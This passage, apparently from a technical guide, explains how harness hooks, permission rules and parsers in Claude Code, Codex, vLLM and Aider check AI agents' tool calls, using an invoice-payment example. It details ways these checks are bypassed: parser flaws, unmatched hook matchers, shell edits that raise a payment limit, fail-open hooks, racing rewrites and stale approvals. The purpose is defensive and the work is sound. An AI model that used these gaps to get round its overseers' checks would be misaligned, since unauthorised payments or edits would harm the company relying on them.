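Parsing happens before any hook that a harness runs on finished calls, so a flaw in the parser can do damage that the hook can't stop. For example, when vLLM's parser for the Qwen3-Coder models didn't recognise an argument's type, it passed the argument to Python's `eval()`, which executes text as code. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2025-9141* (August 2025) warns that a logged-in user could use this flaw to execute code on the server.

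The parser should have treated the argument only as data. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and lists versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1 as affected, with the fix in 0.10.1.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the impact important rather than critical because an attacker needs valid login details. But when an agent reads email, the person who writes the text may not be the person who has the login. A hook that refused every call to `pay_invoice` would not have helped, because the code would already have run on the inference server.

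The danger of `eval()` was well known. Bray's 2017 JSON standard warns that using it to parse JSON is generally an unacceptable security risk, because the text could contain executable code. Python has a safer function, `ast.literal_eval`, which reads values such as numbers, strings and lists without running code.

Other flaws in vLLM's parsers could stall the server. In May 2025 GitLab (2025) published an advisory on the parser for Python-like calls, which used a search pattern so complex that certain inputs made it extremely slow. Intruder lists the affected versions as 0.6.4 up to 0.9.0, which contains the patch. secualive.jp's *CVE-2025-71379* (2026) describes similar patterns elsewhere in vLLM, including in the parser for Phi-4-mini, that 0.9.0 also fixed. Stalling the parser doesn't trigger a payment, but if a developer copied such a pattern into a check, the check could time out, and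 a harness that fails open would then let the payment through.

Upgrading fixes all of these flaws. A company can also limit the damage from the next one by keeping the bank's credentials off the machine that parses the model's output, since only the handler needs them.

### Edits with no tool call

Some harnesses act on the model's text without ever producing a tool call. Aider, an open-source programming assistant, asks the model to write its file edits as text. Aider's *Edit formats* describes several ways to do this. In the simplest, the model returns a complete new copy of each file it changes. In another, it writes the lines to find and their replacements.

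Suppose a company keeps its payment limit in a file called `limits.py`, and a programmer asks the assistant to tidy up the code. The model's reply might include this edit (Aider also expects a code fence around the block):

```text
limits.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
MAX_PAYMENT = 100
=======
MAX_PAYMENT = 2000
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

Aider parses the block and saves the change to the local file. It doesn't look up a tool name or dispatch to a handler, so a hook that runs before each tool call has nothing to intercept. The next time the agent asks to pay 1,200, a check that reads its limit from `limits.py` would approve the payment.

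The parser also decides which file to change. In Aider's standard format, the path comes just before the code fence. Gemini models often fail to follow that rule, so Aider has a variant with the path inside the fence. A check that searched the raw text for protected file names would need to apply the parser's rules for every format in use. A check between the parser and the code that writes the file would be more reliable, because the parser has already determined the path by then.

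Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* compared edit formats on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Returning whole files as plain text worked best, and edits sent through OpenAI's function-calling interface did worse for every model tested. Those models are now several generations old, so the result helps explain why Aider chose text but is weaker evidence for making the same choice today.

At least one project has gone the other way. pkg.go.dev's *editblock* (2026) documents a Go package that used to extract edits from the model's prose. Its developers removed that code because each edit now arrives as a tool call with the path as a typed argument. A hook can therefore read the path before anything changes, but the call doesn't establish exactly which lines will change, because the package locates them by fuzzy matching. For a sensitive file such as `limits.py`, the harness should compute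 the exact change and pass it to the check before writing it.

### Parse once and share the result

Most of these disagreements disappear if the harness parses the call once, rejects anything ambiguous, and gives the check and the handler the same object. In Python, the core of it takes a few lines:

```python
def reject_duplicates(pairs):
    result = dict(pairs)
    if len(result) != len(pairs):
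        raise ValueError("duplicate name in arguments")
    return result

args = json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=reject_duplicates)
call = PayInvoice(**args)

if check(call):
    pay_invoice(call)
```

The first function rejects any object that contains the same name twice, including the call with amounts of 120 and 1200. `PayInvoice` stands for a class that rejects unknown arguments and wrong types, and fills in defaults such as the currency. The check then receives every value that the handler will use. The handler takes the finished object instead of the original text, so it cannot read the amount differently. This works only if nothing changes the object after the check.

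Rejecting ambiguous calls will sometimes block a harmless one. For example, if both amounts were 120, the payment would have been correct under any reading. Blocking such a call does little harm, because the harness can return an error describing the problem and the model can write the call again.

Red Hat's advice appears to conflict with this, since it recommends that inference servers recognise every model's format and treat "arguments" and "parameters" as the same label. That tolerance is useful, and it is safe if one parser applies it before the check. It becomes dangerous when the check and the handler each apply their own tolerant rules. A call that contains both labels, with 120 under one and 1,200 under the other, should still be an error.

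If the handler is on an MCP server, the harness can't pass it the approved object directly, but it can discard the model's text and write a new message from that object. The server still has to parse this message, but the message contains one amount, no unexpected escapes and no missing defaults, so there are far fewer ways for the two parsers to disagree. The server should also apply the same rules when it parses, since other clients may send messages without these safeguards.

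A company that runs vLLM controls the first parser and could supply one that rejects duplicates, but a company that uses a commercial API doesn't have that control. The standard Hermes parser reduces a duplicate amount in a complete response to a single 1200 before the harness receives it. The harness then can't detect the duplicate, but at least the check and the handler will both read 1200. A check on the raw text can still refuse a payment, but approval should depend on the parsed object because the handler will use that object.

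## What can a hook see and change before a tool is dispatched?

Most checks on tool calls run between parsing and the handler, and many harnesses offer a hook there.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the pre-dispatch hook is named `PreToolUse`. Besides writing software, Claude Code can call tools on any MCP server, including one that pays invoices.

### What the hook receives

Suppose `pay_invoice` is on an MCP server named `billing`. Claude Code then calls the tool `mcp__billing__pay_invoice`, and a hook that runs before the payment receives an object like this:

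```json
{
  "session_id": "s-42",
  "cwd": "/work/accounts",
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "mcp__billing__pay_invoice",
  "tool_input": {"invoice_id": "A-17", "amount": 120},
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
  "mcp_server": {"name": "billing", "source": "project"}
}
```

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes five kinds of hook. A command hook is a program that reads this object from its standard input, and an HTTP hook is a web address that Claude Code sends the object to. The other three call a tool on an MCP server, prompt a Claude model for a decision, or start a second agent that can read files before it answers.

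Before any hook runs, Claude Code rejects unknown tool names and arguments that break the schema, so a call with "all of it" as the amount never reaches the hook. It also makes the paths in its file tools absolute, so a hook that protects `/work/accounts/limits.py` receives that full path even if the model wrote only `limits.py`. On Windows, however, the path has backslashes. Anthropic warns that a hook that searches it for `/src/` will never match, so the edit it was meant to block goes ahead.

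The arguments a hook receives can include text that the model never put in the call. When Claude asks the user to approve a finished plan, the plan is in a file and the call's arguments are typically empty. Claude Code adds the plan's text to the arguments before it runs the hooks.

The payment object doesn't contain the employee's request, the supplier's email or the amount the company owes. A command hook runs with the user's full permissions, so it can look up invoice A-17 in the ledger. A hook that uses a model to judge the call sends the model only this object and the developer's instructions, so the model can't check the ledger. An agent hook's second agent could read a ledger file, but Anthropic calls agent hooks experimental and recommends command hooks for production.

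The `mcp_server` field gives the server's name and where its definition came from. Anthropic advises developers to base trust on the source, because the name alone doesn't establish which server will receive the payment.

### What the hook can do to a payment

A `PreToolUse` hook can return one of four decisions: "deny", "ask", "allow" or "defer". If the model requests 1,200 for an invoice of 120, the hook can deny the call like this:

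```json
{"hookSpecificOutput": {
  "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
  "permissionDecision": "deny",
  "permissionDecisionReason": "Invoice A-17 is for 120, not 1200."}}
```

Claude Code cancels the call and passes the reason to the model, which can then request the right amount. A command hook can also deny a call by exiting with code 2.

"Ask" shows the user an approval prompt labeled with the hook's origin. A company's hook could return "deny" for any payment that doesn't match the ledger and "ask" for matching payments above 100.

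Returning "allow" skips the permission prompt. A hook that simply finds no reason to block a call should return nothing, which sends the call through Claude Code's normal permission process. Anthropic stresses that exiting without output doesn't approve the call.

If a developer's logging hook in Claude Code returned "allow", the company would lose most of its approval prompts. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot SDK includes a logging hook that returns the same decision after printing each tool's name and arguments, but GitHub labels that example as allowing all tools, so the approval is intended.

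"Defer" is for programs that run Claude Code with nobody at the terminal. Claude Code stops with the payment still pending, and the calling program can ask someone in the accounts department before resuming the session. By default, the session stays on disk for 30 days. When it resumes, the hook runs again and can allow or deny the payment.

However, "defer" works only if the model makes a single tool call in that turn. If the model requests the payment and a ledger update together, Claude Code ignores "defer", logs a warning and uses the normal permission process. A company that defers large payments therefore shouldn't also have a rule that approves them automatically.

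A hook can also return `updatedInput`, which replaces the call's arguments. Denying the call is better than rewriting it when an amount is wrong, because denial keeps the model's history accurate. Rewriting is better for changes that don't need to appear in that history, such as removing a password from an outgoing search query.

In auto mode, a classifier reviews calls in place of the user. It reviews the arguments the model wrote, so Claude Code may deny a call that a hook has since rewritten. The model can then request the rewritten version itself and have that reviewed.

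### Permission rules and hooks

Claude Code also has permission rules, which users and administrators write in its settings files. A rule can deny a tool, make Claude Code ask before each use, or allow the tool without asking. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and stops at the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

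Hooks run before the approval prompt, but they don't replace the rules. The table shows how the two combine for a payment.

| Hook's answer | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Allow | Claude Code blocks the payment |
| Allow | Deny | Claude Code blocks the payment |
| Allow | Ask | The user gets a prompt |
| Allow | None | The payment normally runs without a prompt |
| Nothing | Allow | The payment normally runs without a prompt |
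| Nothing | None | The permission mode determines whether the user gets a prompt |

An MCP server can mark a tool as requiring user interaction. Claude Code then shows the approval prompt even if a hook returns "allow", so the developer of the billing server could require a person's approval for every payment.

Permission rules are simpler than hooks but can express less. A rule can require approval for every payment, but limiting payments to 100 requires a hook because rules only match text and can't compare numbers. Rules also can't easily match an MCP tool's arguments. Claude Code skips any such rule in a settings file and lists it as invalid, although developers can pass a deny rule of this kind on the command line.

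Claude Code runs `PreToolUse` hooks before it checks the permission mode, so a company can use a hook to deny a tool call even when an employee has turned off permission prompts.

The one exception is a mod, a newer kind of Claude Code plug-in that can run its own check after the hooks have finished. A mod can approve a payment that a hook has blocked if the machine has no administrator-managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. Otherwise, the hook's block stands by default.

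A hook also has to be installed wherever the agent runs. Cloud sessions don't read the user's personal settings file, so a payment check in that file runs only on the user's own machine. Users can also switch off their hooks with a single setting. Users and project settings can't switch off hooks that an administrator installs through managed settings, so a company's payment check belongs there.

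Hooks from settings files also run for calls made by a subagent, a second agent that Claude starts for part of a task, so they still check the payment if Claude hands it to a subagent. The object these hooks receive identifies the subagent. A hook defined in a subagent's own file runs only while that subagent is working, so it wouldn't check a payment made by the main agent.

### When a matcher misses the tool

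A hook can have a matcher, a pattern that selects which tools the hook applies to. If the pattern doesn't match a tool's name, the hook doesn't run for that tool, and nothing in the conversation shows that a check was missing.

A matcher that contains only letters, digits and a few plain characters must equal the whole tool name. If it contains any other character, it is a regular expression, which can match part of the name.

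| Matcher | Does the hook run before `mcp__billing__pay_invoice`? |
|---|---|
| `mcp__billing__pay_invoice` | Yes |
| `mcp__billing__.*` | Yes, and before every other tool on the server |
| `mcp__billing` | No, because no tool has exactly this name |
| `MCP__billing__pay_invoice` | No, because matchers are case-sensitive |
| None | Yes, and before almost every other tool |

The mistake in the third row is easy to make because the same text works in a permission rule. A rule that denies `mcp__billing` covers every tool on the server, but a hook with that matcher never runs. If the company later distributes the billing server in a plug-in, the tool's name changes to include the plug-in's name, and a matcher for the old name stops working.

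Even a correct matcher covers only the tools it names. Anthropic's sample code for its Agent SDK framework includes a hook that denies edits to a settings file called `.env`. The hook's matcher is `Write|Edit`, which names two file tools. Claude can also change files with shell commands, and the hook wouldn't run before those.

The payment limit in `limits.py` has the same weakness. If a hook protects that file only from `Write` and `Edit`, the model could raise the limit with a shell command and then pay 1,200.

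Anthropic's guide warns about such edits and suggests scanning the project for changed files, either once per turn or after individual shell calls. A scan at the end of the turn could find the new limit after the payment had gone out. A scan after each shell call could catch the edit earlier but would not prevent it. It would be better to store a payment limit where the agent has no write permission.

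A matcher for the shell can miss commands too. On Windows without Git Bash, which provides a Unix-style shell, Claude Code uses the `PowerShell` tool instead of `Bash`, so a hook that matches only `Bash` never runs there. Anthropic advises matching both tools.

Claude Code can also start shell commands with a tool called `Monitor`. Since version 2.1.314, hooks with a `Bash` matcher have run for these commands too. They can deny a command or require the user's approval, but Claude Code ignores any decision to allow the command, or any rewrite of it, that they return. A developer who makes commands safe by rewriting them therefore has to name `Monitor` in the matcher or deny the unsafe commands.

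For a check on payments, the safest choice may be to leave out the matcher and have the program inspect every tool name itself. This starts an extra process before each call, but it also covers new tools that an outdated pattern would miss. The program should refuse payment tools it doesn't recognise.

A few actions don't trigger `PreToolUse`, whatever the matcher. For example, when a user mentions a file with an @ sign, Claude Code normally inserts the file's contents into the prompt without a tool call.

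### Filtering shell commands

Developers can narrow a hook further with an `if` filter, which checks the arguments as well as the tool's name. If the company also has a command-line program called `bankpay`, the filter `Bash(bankpay *)` starts the hook only for shell commands that use that program.

One shell command can contain several others, so Claude Code examines each part. Applied to `bankpay`, the documented rules give these results:

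| Filter | Shell command | Does the hook run? |
|---|---|---|
| `Bash(bankpay *)` | `ls && bankpay A-17` | Yes, because the second command matches |
| `Bash(bankpay *)` | `echo $(bankpay A-17)` | Yes, because Claude Code checks nested commands |
| `Bash(bankpay *)` | `echo $(date)` | No |
| `Bash(bankpay send *)` | `echo $(date)` | Yes, although it has nothing to do with payments |

The last row reflects a cautious choice, since running the hook unnecessarily takes a little time, while missing a run could cost 120. When a filter specifies more than the program's name, Claude Code runs the hook for any command that contains a nested command or a variable. It also runs the hook whenever it can't determine what a shell command will do.

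Anthropic calls the filter best-effort and recommends permission rules for anything that must always be denied or allowed. But it also warns that a `Bash` rule is not a security boundary around a program either, because the rule matches the command's text. A rule for `bankpay` covers the form Claude usually writes but not others, such as the same program called by its full path. Anthropic recommends hooks for checking the full text of a command.

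The two pieces of advice are compatible if the hook has no `if` filter, because it then runs for every shell command and can apply the developer's own logic to the whole text. That logic may also fail to recognise an unusual command, so the developer should have the hook refuse any command it can't interpret, or keep the bank's credentials away from the shell.

### When the check itself fails

A check can crash, time out or return something the harness can't read. If the call then goes ahead, the check fails open, and if the harness stops the call, it fails closed. Suppose the company's hook runs this program, in which `ledger_amount` looks up what the company owes:

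```python
event = json.load(sys.stdin)
call = event["tool_input"]
owed = ledger_amount(call["invoice_id"])

if call["amount"] != owed:
    print(f"The ledger amount is {owed}.", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

If the amount is wrong, the hook exits with code 2, and Claude Code blocks the payment. But if the ledger is offline, `ledger_amount` raises an error, and Python exits with code 1. Many programs use 1 to report a failure, but Claude Code treats it as a problem with the hook and lets the payment continue.

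Most other failures have the same result by default:

| What goes wrong | What happens to the payment |
|---|---|
| A command hook can't start because its path is wrong | Continues |
| A command or HTTP hook doesn't finish within its time limit | Continues |
| A command hook prints malformed JSON and exits with code 0 or 1 | Continues |
| An HTTP hook's server is unreachable or returns an error | Continues |
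| An MCP tool used as a hook returns an error, or its server isn't connected | Continues |
| A hook written as an Agent SDK callback times out | Blocked |

"Continues" means the payment goes to the normal permission process, where a person may still have to approve it. If an allow rule covers the tool or the user has turned off prompts, the payment goes through. Command, HTTP and MCP tool hooks have a default time limit of ten minutes, so a stalled check could delay a payment by ten minutes and then fail to stop it.

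Failing open makes sense for many hooks. If a code formatter crashes, few people would want the agent to stop. For payments, though, an outage that blocks a correct payment is usually easier to fix than one that lets a wrong payment through.

Since version 2.1.295, developers have been able to make command and HTTP hooks fail closed by setting `onFailure` to "block":

```json
{"hooks": {"PreToolUse": [{
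  "matcher": "mcp__billing__.*",
  "hooks": [{
    "type": "command",
    "command": "/opt/company/check_payment",
    "args": [],
    "timeout": 10,
    "onFailure": "block"
  }]
}]}}
```

With this setting, a missing program, a timeout or exit code 1 blocks the payment. Hooks that call an MCP tool don't have the setting, so they are a poor choice for a check that must be enforced. Anthropic suggests testing the setting with the program missing and confirming that Claude Code refuses a harmless call.

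`onFailure` doesn't cover some mistakes because Claude Code doesn't count them as failures. If a hook puts "deny" at the wrong level of its JSON output, Claude Code ignores the field without reporting an error. If the user's shell prints a greeting before the JSON, Claude Code treats the whole output as plain text and ignores the decision in it. In both cases the payment continues even though the hook was written to block it.

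Exit code 2 avoids both problems because it blocks the call whatever else the hook prints, even an "allow". It is therefore safer than a JSON answer for a simple refusal.

The hook also has to reach its decision before it finishes. Claude Code stops reading the hook's output soon after the hook's own process ends, so a background process that prints "deny" later has no effect. Developers can run an entire hook in the background with the `async` setting, but then it can only observe calls such as the payment of 120, not stop them.

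### Moving a hook to Codex

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, also has a `PreToolUse` hook, with a similar settings format and the same way to deny a call. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Hooks* described the hook as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do the same work through another tool.

At that time the hook covered MCP tools, file edits and simple shell commands, so it would have run before `pay_invoice` on an MCP server. It didn't cover web search or certain other tools, and it missed some shell commands that used a newer mechanism. If the agent could also pay with `bankpay`, the company couldn't rely on the hook to catch every payment.

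The similar format makes it tempting to copy a hook from Claude Code, and Codex even sets some of the same environment variables to help existing plug-ins work. But several differences could disable the check:

| In the copied hook | In Codex, as of May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Returns "ask" for payments above 100 | Codex reports an error and continues the call |
| Asks a model for a verdict | Codex skips the hook |
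| Checks whether the tool's name is `Edit` | The name is `apply_patch`, although the matcher accepts `Edit` |
| Reads the edited file's path from its own field | The hook receives the whole edit in a `command` field |

The first difference is the most serious for payments. In Claude Code, a hook that returns "ask" has a person review a payment of 120. In Codex, returning "ask" made the hook fail open, which let the call proceed without review. A developer would have to return "deny" there instead.

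Codex also skips any new or changed hook until the user reviews it, unless an administrator manages the hook. This protects users from hooks hidden in other people's projects, since a hook is a program with access to their machine. But updating the definition of a payment check also turns the check off for each user until they approve the new version.

A Codex hook could also rewrite a call, but only if it returned "allow" along with the new arguments. Administrators could use OpenAI's managed settings to install hooks that users could not disable.

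### How early is "before the tool"?

Even within Claude Code, checks that run before a tool can receive different versions of the call. Claude Code compares a permission rule for a tool parameter with the value exactly as the model wrote it. In Anthropic's example, a rule that forbids starting a subagent on the model "opus" doesn't match a call that uses the model's full name. `PreToolUse` runs on arguments that Claude Code has partly processed, as with the absolute file paths.

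A harness could also run its hook before looking up the tool or parsing the arguments, and apply its permission rules afterwards. With calls in OpenAI's format, the hook would then have to parse the argument string itself. If its parser read the string differently from the harness's parser, the hook and the rules could check different payments.

The check may also start before the tool runs but finish too late to stop it. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, input guardrails examine the request an agent receives and can run in parallel with the agent, so the agent might make a payment before the guardrail finishes. The SDK also has guardrails for individual tool calls, but they cover only function tools, which the developer defines in code.

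Claude Code and Codex both have a second hook, `PermissionRequest`, which runs only when the harness is about to request approval. It can spare users routine prompts. If an allow rule already covers `pay_invoice`, this hook normally doesn't run, so it can't enforce a limit on every payment.

The table compares the four hooks. The entries for Codex date from May 2026.

| Hook | When it runs | What it receives | What it can do | When it fails | What it misses |
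|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code `PreToolUse` | After validation, before any approval prompt | Tool name, processed arguments, session, subagent and MCP server | Deny, ask, allow, defer or rewrite | The call usually continues, unless the developer sets `onFailure` to "block" | Files the user mentions with @, and the tool that ends a conversation |
| Claude Code `PermissionRequest` | When Claude Code is about to ask for approval | Tool name and arguments, sometimes with suggested new rules | Allow, deny or rewrite | The normal approval process usually continues | Calls that need no approval |
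| Codex `PreToolUse` | Before a supported tool runs | Tool name, arguments, session and permission mode | Deny, rewrite or add information for the model | The call continues after an unsupported answer | Some shell commands, web search and certain other tools |
| Codex `PermissionRequest` | When Codex is about to ask for approval | Tool name and arguments, sometimes with a reason | Allow or deny | Answers that use reserved fields fail closed | Calls that need no approval |

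The same program can have different effects at the two Claude Code hooks. At `PreToolUse`, exit code 2 blocks the payment. At `PermissionRequest`, exit code 2 without a JSON decision changes nothing, and Claude Code discards the program's error message. The user still gets the permission prompt and can approve the 1,200 without learning that the amount failed the company's check.

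## How can the call that runs differ from the call that was checked?

A harness can parse a payment correctly, get it approved and still send the bank a different amount. Other code may edit the arguments between the check and the handler, or the invoice they refer to may change while the arguments stay the same. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, because the program checks something and relies on it later.

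Security tools that wrap system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, had this fault long before agents did. Such a wrapper reads a request's arguments from the program's memory to decide whether to allow it, and the operating system then reads the same memory again to carry it out. If another part of the program changes the memory between the two reads, the wrapper can approve one file name while the system opens another. Garfinkel (2003) described these race conditions in *Traps and Pitfalls*, and Watson (2007) demonstrated them against several wrappers in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*. An agent harness has the same weakness whenever a hook checks one version of a call and the handler runs another.

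### A second hook rewrites the payment

Suppose invoice A-17 is for 120 euros, but the company pays from a dollar account and allows at most 125 dollars per payment. One hook enforces the limit. Another converts euros to dollars, at 1.10 dollars to the euro. If the harness runs the hooks one after the other, the result depends on the order:

| Order | Amount the limit hook reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
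| Limit, then conversion | 120 | The bank receives a request for 132 |
| Conversion, then limit | 132 | The limit hook refuses the payment |

Both hooks do what their developers intended, but in the first row the limit hook approved a payment of 120 and the bank never received a payment of that amount.

### Hooks that run at the same time

Ordering the hooks correctly doesn't help in Claude Code, because it runs all matching hooks in parallel, as Anthropic's *hooks guide* explains. Both hooks receive the original 120. The limit hook doesn't block it, the conversion hook returns 132, and Claude Code combines the two results into a payment of 132, which the limit hook never checked.

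When hooks return different decisions about whether a call may run, Claude Code applies the strictest, in the order deny, defer, ask, allow. But if several hooks return new arguments, it uses those from the last hook to finish, and Anthropic warns that the finishing order is unpredictable.

Suppose the company adds a third hook, which deducts an early-payment discount of 10 euros. The correct payment is now 110 euros, or 121 dollars. But the conversion hook returns 132 and the discount hook returns 110, and Claude Code uses whichever value arrives last, so the result is never 121. Anthropic advises against letting more than one hook modify the same tool's input.

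Claude Code lets every hook finish before it combines the results, so a hook that deducts 120 from the monthly budget does so even if another hook denies the payment. It's better to update the budget after the payment has gone through.

Codex had the same design in May 2026. According to OpenAI's documentation, matching hooks started concurrently, so one could not prevent another from starting. The documentation gave no rule for resolving different rewrites from two hooks, so a developer can't count on either one. As in Claude Code, the safe arrangement is to have a single hook do all the rewriting for a given tool.

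Codex has since gained hooks that run in the background. Vaughan (2026), in *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*, shows that the tool runs as soon as such a hook starts, and advises against using background hooks to block or rewrite a call. A limit check run in the background might finish after the bank had received the money.

Approval prompts can involve a race too. When a program built on Claude Code supplies its own approval function, Claude Code runs any `PermissionRequest` hooks alongside it, and Anthropic says that the first decision applies. If a hook allows the payment in a tenth of a second, the manager's refusal a minute later has no effect. `PermissionRequest` hooks can also rewrite a call after the `PreToolUse` hooks have checked the original amount.

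### Checking again after a rewrite

The obvious remedy is to repeat the checks on the rewritten call. Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, develops this remedy for a simulated system that orders stock. Every order must pass three checks, which Besanson calls gates: whether the agent may place an order of that value, whether the order fits the cost and carbon budgets, and whether the data behind it are valid.

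The data gate can also correct an order. If a product's unit cost looks out of date, the gate replaces it with a trusted value, which changes the order's total. The spending gate's earlier approval then applies to a total that no longer exists. Besanson's protocol, remediate and regate, deals with this in four steps:

1. Run the gate that can correct the order, and apply its correction.
2. Recalculate everything that depends on the corrected value, such as the total.
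3. Run every gate on the corrected order, including the gate that made the correction.
4. Apply the strictest answer.

For invoice A-17, the harness would convert 120 to 132 and only then ask the limit hook, which would refuse.

Besanson compared this protocol with checking each order once, in its original form, and set each spending cap between the order's totals before and after correction. In one case, the cap was 35.54 and correction raised the total from 31.06 to 40.02. Out of 10,164 decisions in one run, the single check let through 239 orders that exceeded their cap. The average over 30 runs was 207.5 per run. With the second round of checks, an audit found no violations in any of the 30 runs, and the gates never held back an order that was clean, authorised and within budget.

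These figures don't measure how often real agents have the problem. Besanson acknowledges building the scenario so that a single check would fail. The study took its orders from public retail data, added artificial errors, and used no language model. It does show that individually correct checks can together let a forbidden order through, and that a second round catches it under the stated assumptions.

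One assumption is that running a correction twice has the same effect as running it once. The currency hook violates this assumption, because a second run would turn 132 into 145.20. Including the currency in the arguments fixes this, since the hook can then convert 120 EUR to 132 USD and leave amounts already in dollars unchanged.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the model may request exactly the call that a hook produced by rewriting an earlier one. Anthropic says the hook still runs and can deny the call, but Claude Code discards any further rewrite. The call that runs is therefore the one the classifier reviewed.

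Rechecking gets harder when two hooks can make corrections. Besanson let the budget gate shrink an order to fit the budget, then applied the two corrections in both orders. The results differed in 86 of 243 test cases. The order also matters in the invoice example if the limit hook trims payments above 125 to 125 instead of refusing them. Converting first turns 120 into 132, which the hook trims to 125. Trimming first leaves 120 unchanged, and the conversion then produces 132, above the limit.

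Besanson concludes that the order of corrections belongs in the written policy, where people can version and audit it. For the two corrections in the study, a fixed order followed by a full round of checks was enough. With three or more, a later correction can make an earlier one necessary again, and Besanson does not solve that general case.

The corrected value can also be wrong. Besanson's data gate took its replacements from values it had previously accepted, including plausible errors that no gate could detect. In the main test, with daily decisions, an average of 14.7 replacements per run came from such errors. Reusing values only after three consecutive consistent readings cut the average to 0.2. In a smaller weekly test, some runs had no bad replacements even without this rule, so the planned run-by-run comparison failed. A currency hook that stores the last exchange rate it read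 can reuse a wrong rate in the same way, and a second round of checks won't catch the error if the resulting amount is within the limit.

### Putting the rewrite and the check in one hook

A developer can't make Claude Code run its hooks twice, but one program can do both jobs in the right order:

```python
event = json.load(sys.stdin)
args = dict(event["tool_input"])

if args["currency"] == "EUR":
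    args["amount"] = round(args["amount"] * usd_per_eur(), 2)
    args["currency"] = "USD"

if args["currency"] != "USD" or args["amount"] > 125:
    print("The payment is not within the 125 dollar limit.", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)

print(json.dumps({"hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "updatedInput": args}}))
```

The limit now applies to 132, and the program blocks the payment. This works only if no other hook rewrites the same call. The developer also has to set `onFailure` to "block", or a failed exchange-rate lookup would let the original payment continue.

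In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, a post about Besanson's paper, Vaughan suggests a different arrangement for Codex, with a rewriting hook listed first and a second hook that checks the final command. Vaughan says Codex runs hooks in the order listed and passes each one's output to the next. That contradicts OpenAI's documentation from May and Vaughan's earlier post, *Codex CLI Hooks* (2026), which described hooks running in parallel, with Codex combining the results afterwards.

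If the hooks run in parallel, the second hook receives the original command, so it doesn't check the changed one. Codex may have changed between the versions these pages describe. A developer can test this by listing a hook that changes a harmless command, followed by one that logs the command it receives. Unless the test shows that the second hook receives the changed command, the single program is safer. In Codex, that program would also have to return "allow" with the new arguments.

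Vaughan also proposes that Codex let a hook request new checks after a rewrite, and that Codex record the values before and after each change. An auditor could use that record to trace the 132 back to the currency hook.

### A pause between approval and payment

Besanson's guarantee holds only if nothing relevant changes between the last check and the action. That is plausible when the handler runs a few milliseconds later, but less plausible when a person takes days to approve a payment.

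OpenAI's Agents SDK supports such waits. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the cycle, which would work like this for `pay_invoice`:

1. The model requests the payment. Because the developer has marked the tool as needing approval, the SDK records an interruption instead of running the handler.
2. The SDK returns the pending call to the developer's application, along with a state object from which the run can resume.
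3. The application shows the payment to a manager, who approves or rejects it.
4. The application resumes the same run from the saved state, and the SDK runs the tool if the manager approved.

If the review takes a while, the application can save the state and load it later. OpenAI stresses that this is still the same run, so the model doesn't start again and reconsider the payment.

Suppose the agent requests a payment of 120 for invoice A-17 on Friday and the application stores the run. On Saturday the supplier issues a credit note for 40. On Monday the manager approves the request, and the handler pays 120 for an invoice on which the company owes 80. If a colleague had already paid the invoice by hand, the company would pay it twice. The call never changed, so comparing it with the approved version would not reveal either error.

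None of the four steps rechecks the ledger. The developer has to add that check, preferably in the handler, which runs after the wait. OpenAI also recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, though its reason is that guardrails attached to an agent don't run around every tool call.

Claude Code's "defer" decision at least allows a new check, because the `PreToolUse` hook runs again when the session resumes. The hook would find the credit note if it looked up the invoice each time, but not if it only checked whether the manager had approved. Anthropic sets no separate time limit on a deferred call, so the developer has to decide how old an approval may be.

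The gap also exists when the model does the checking. An agent might read invoice A-17, find 120 owing, spend several minutes on other invoices and then pay 120 even if the amount owed has changed. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) presented what they describe as the first study of this fault in language-model agents, with a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks. To counter the fault, they tried rewriting the prompt, monitoring the outside state for changes, and fusing tools. For invoices, fusing could mean one tool that looks up the amount and pays it, so the agent has no time to act on an old figure.

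With all three combined, the share of executed runs with the fault fell from 12% to 8%. That reduction is useful, but a company shouldn't rely on these measures alone to stop a payment.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on the subject. One of them examined ten open-source browser agents and found the fault to be common and exploitable, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

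### Tying the approval to one exact payment

A harness can at least stop anyone from using an approval for a different payment, for example by storing a digest of the approved arguments. A digest is a short value calculated from text. Changing 132 to 133 produces a different digest, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, it is practically impossible to find two texts with the same one.

The Internet-Draft by Das builds a protocol on this idea. Suppose a manager is willing to approve the 132 dollars as an exception to the limit. The harness would proceed as follows:

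1. Parse the call and write its arguments in a canonical form, with one fixed order and spelling. Here that gives `{"amount":132,"currency":"USD","invoice_id":"A-17"}`.
2. Calculate the digest of that text and hold the call.
3. Once the manager or a policy approves, issue an authority, a record that permits this one call.
4. At dispatch, calculate the digest again from the arguments that the handler is about to receive, and compare the two.
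5. Confirm that the authority exists, hasn't expired, hasn't been used and applies to this dispatch point.
6. Mark the authority as used, then invoke the handler.

The canonical form prevents false alarms from differences in spacing or name order, but it requires the parser to have already rejected duplicate names. Das calculates the digest soon after parsing, so a harness with rewriting hooks should run them before that step. Otherwise the currency conversion would make the comparison at dispatch fail.

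In simplified form, the authority for this payment might look like this:

```json
{"authority_id": "auth-7",
 "tool": "pay_invoice",
 "destination": "billing",
 "arguments_digest": "(SHA-256 of the canonical arguments)",
 "expires_at": "2026-10-07T15:10:00Z",
 "used": false}
```

Each field stops a different mistake:

| After the manager approves 132 | What stops the payment |
|---|---|
| A hook changes the amount to 1,320 | The digests differ |
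| The harness connects to another server that also has a `pay_invoice` tool | The destination differs |
| The application resumes the run a week later | The authority has expired |
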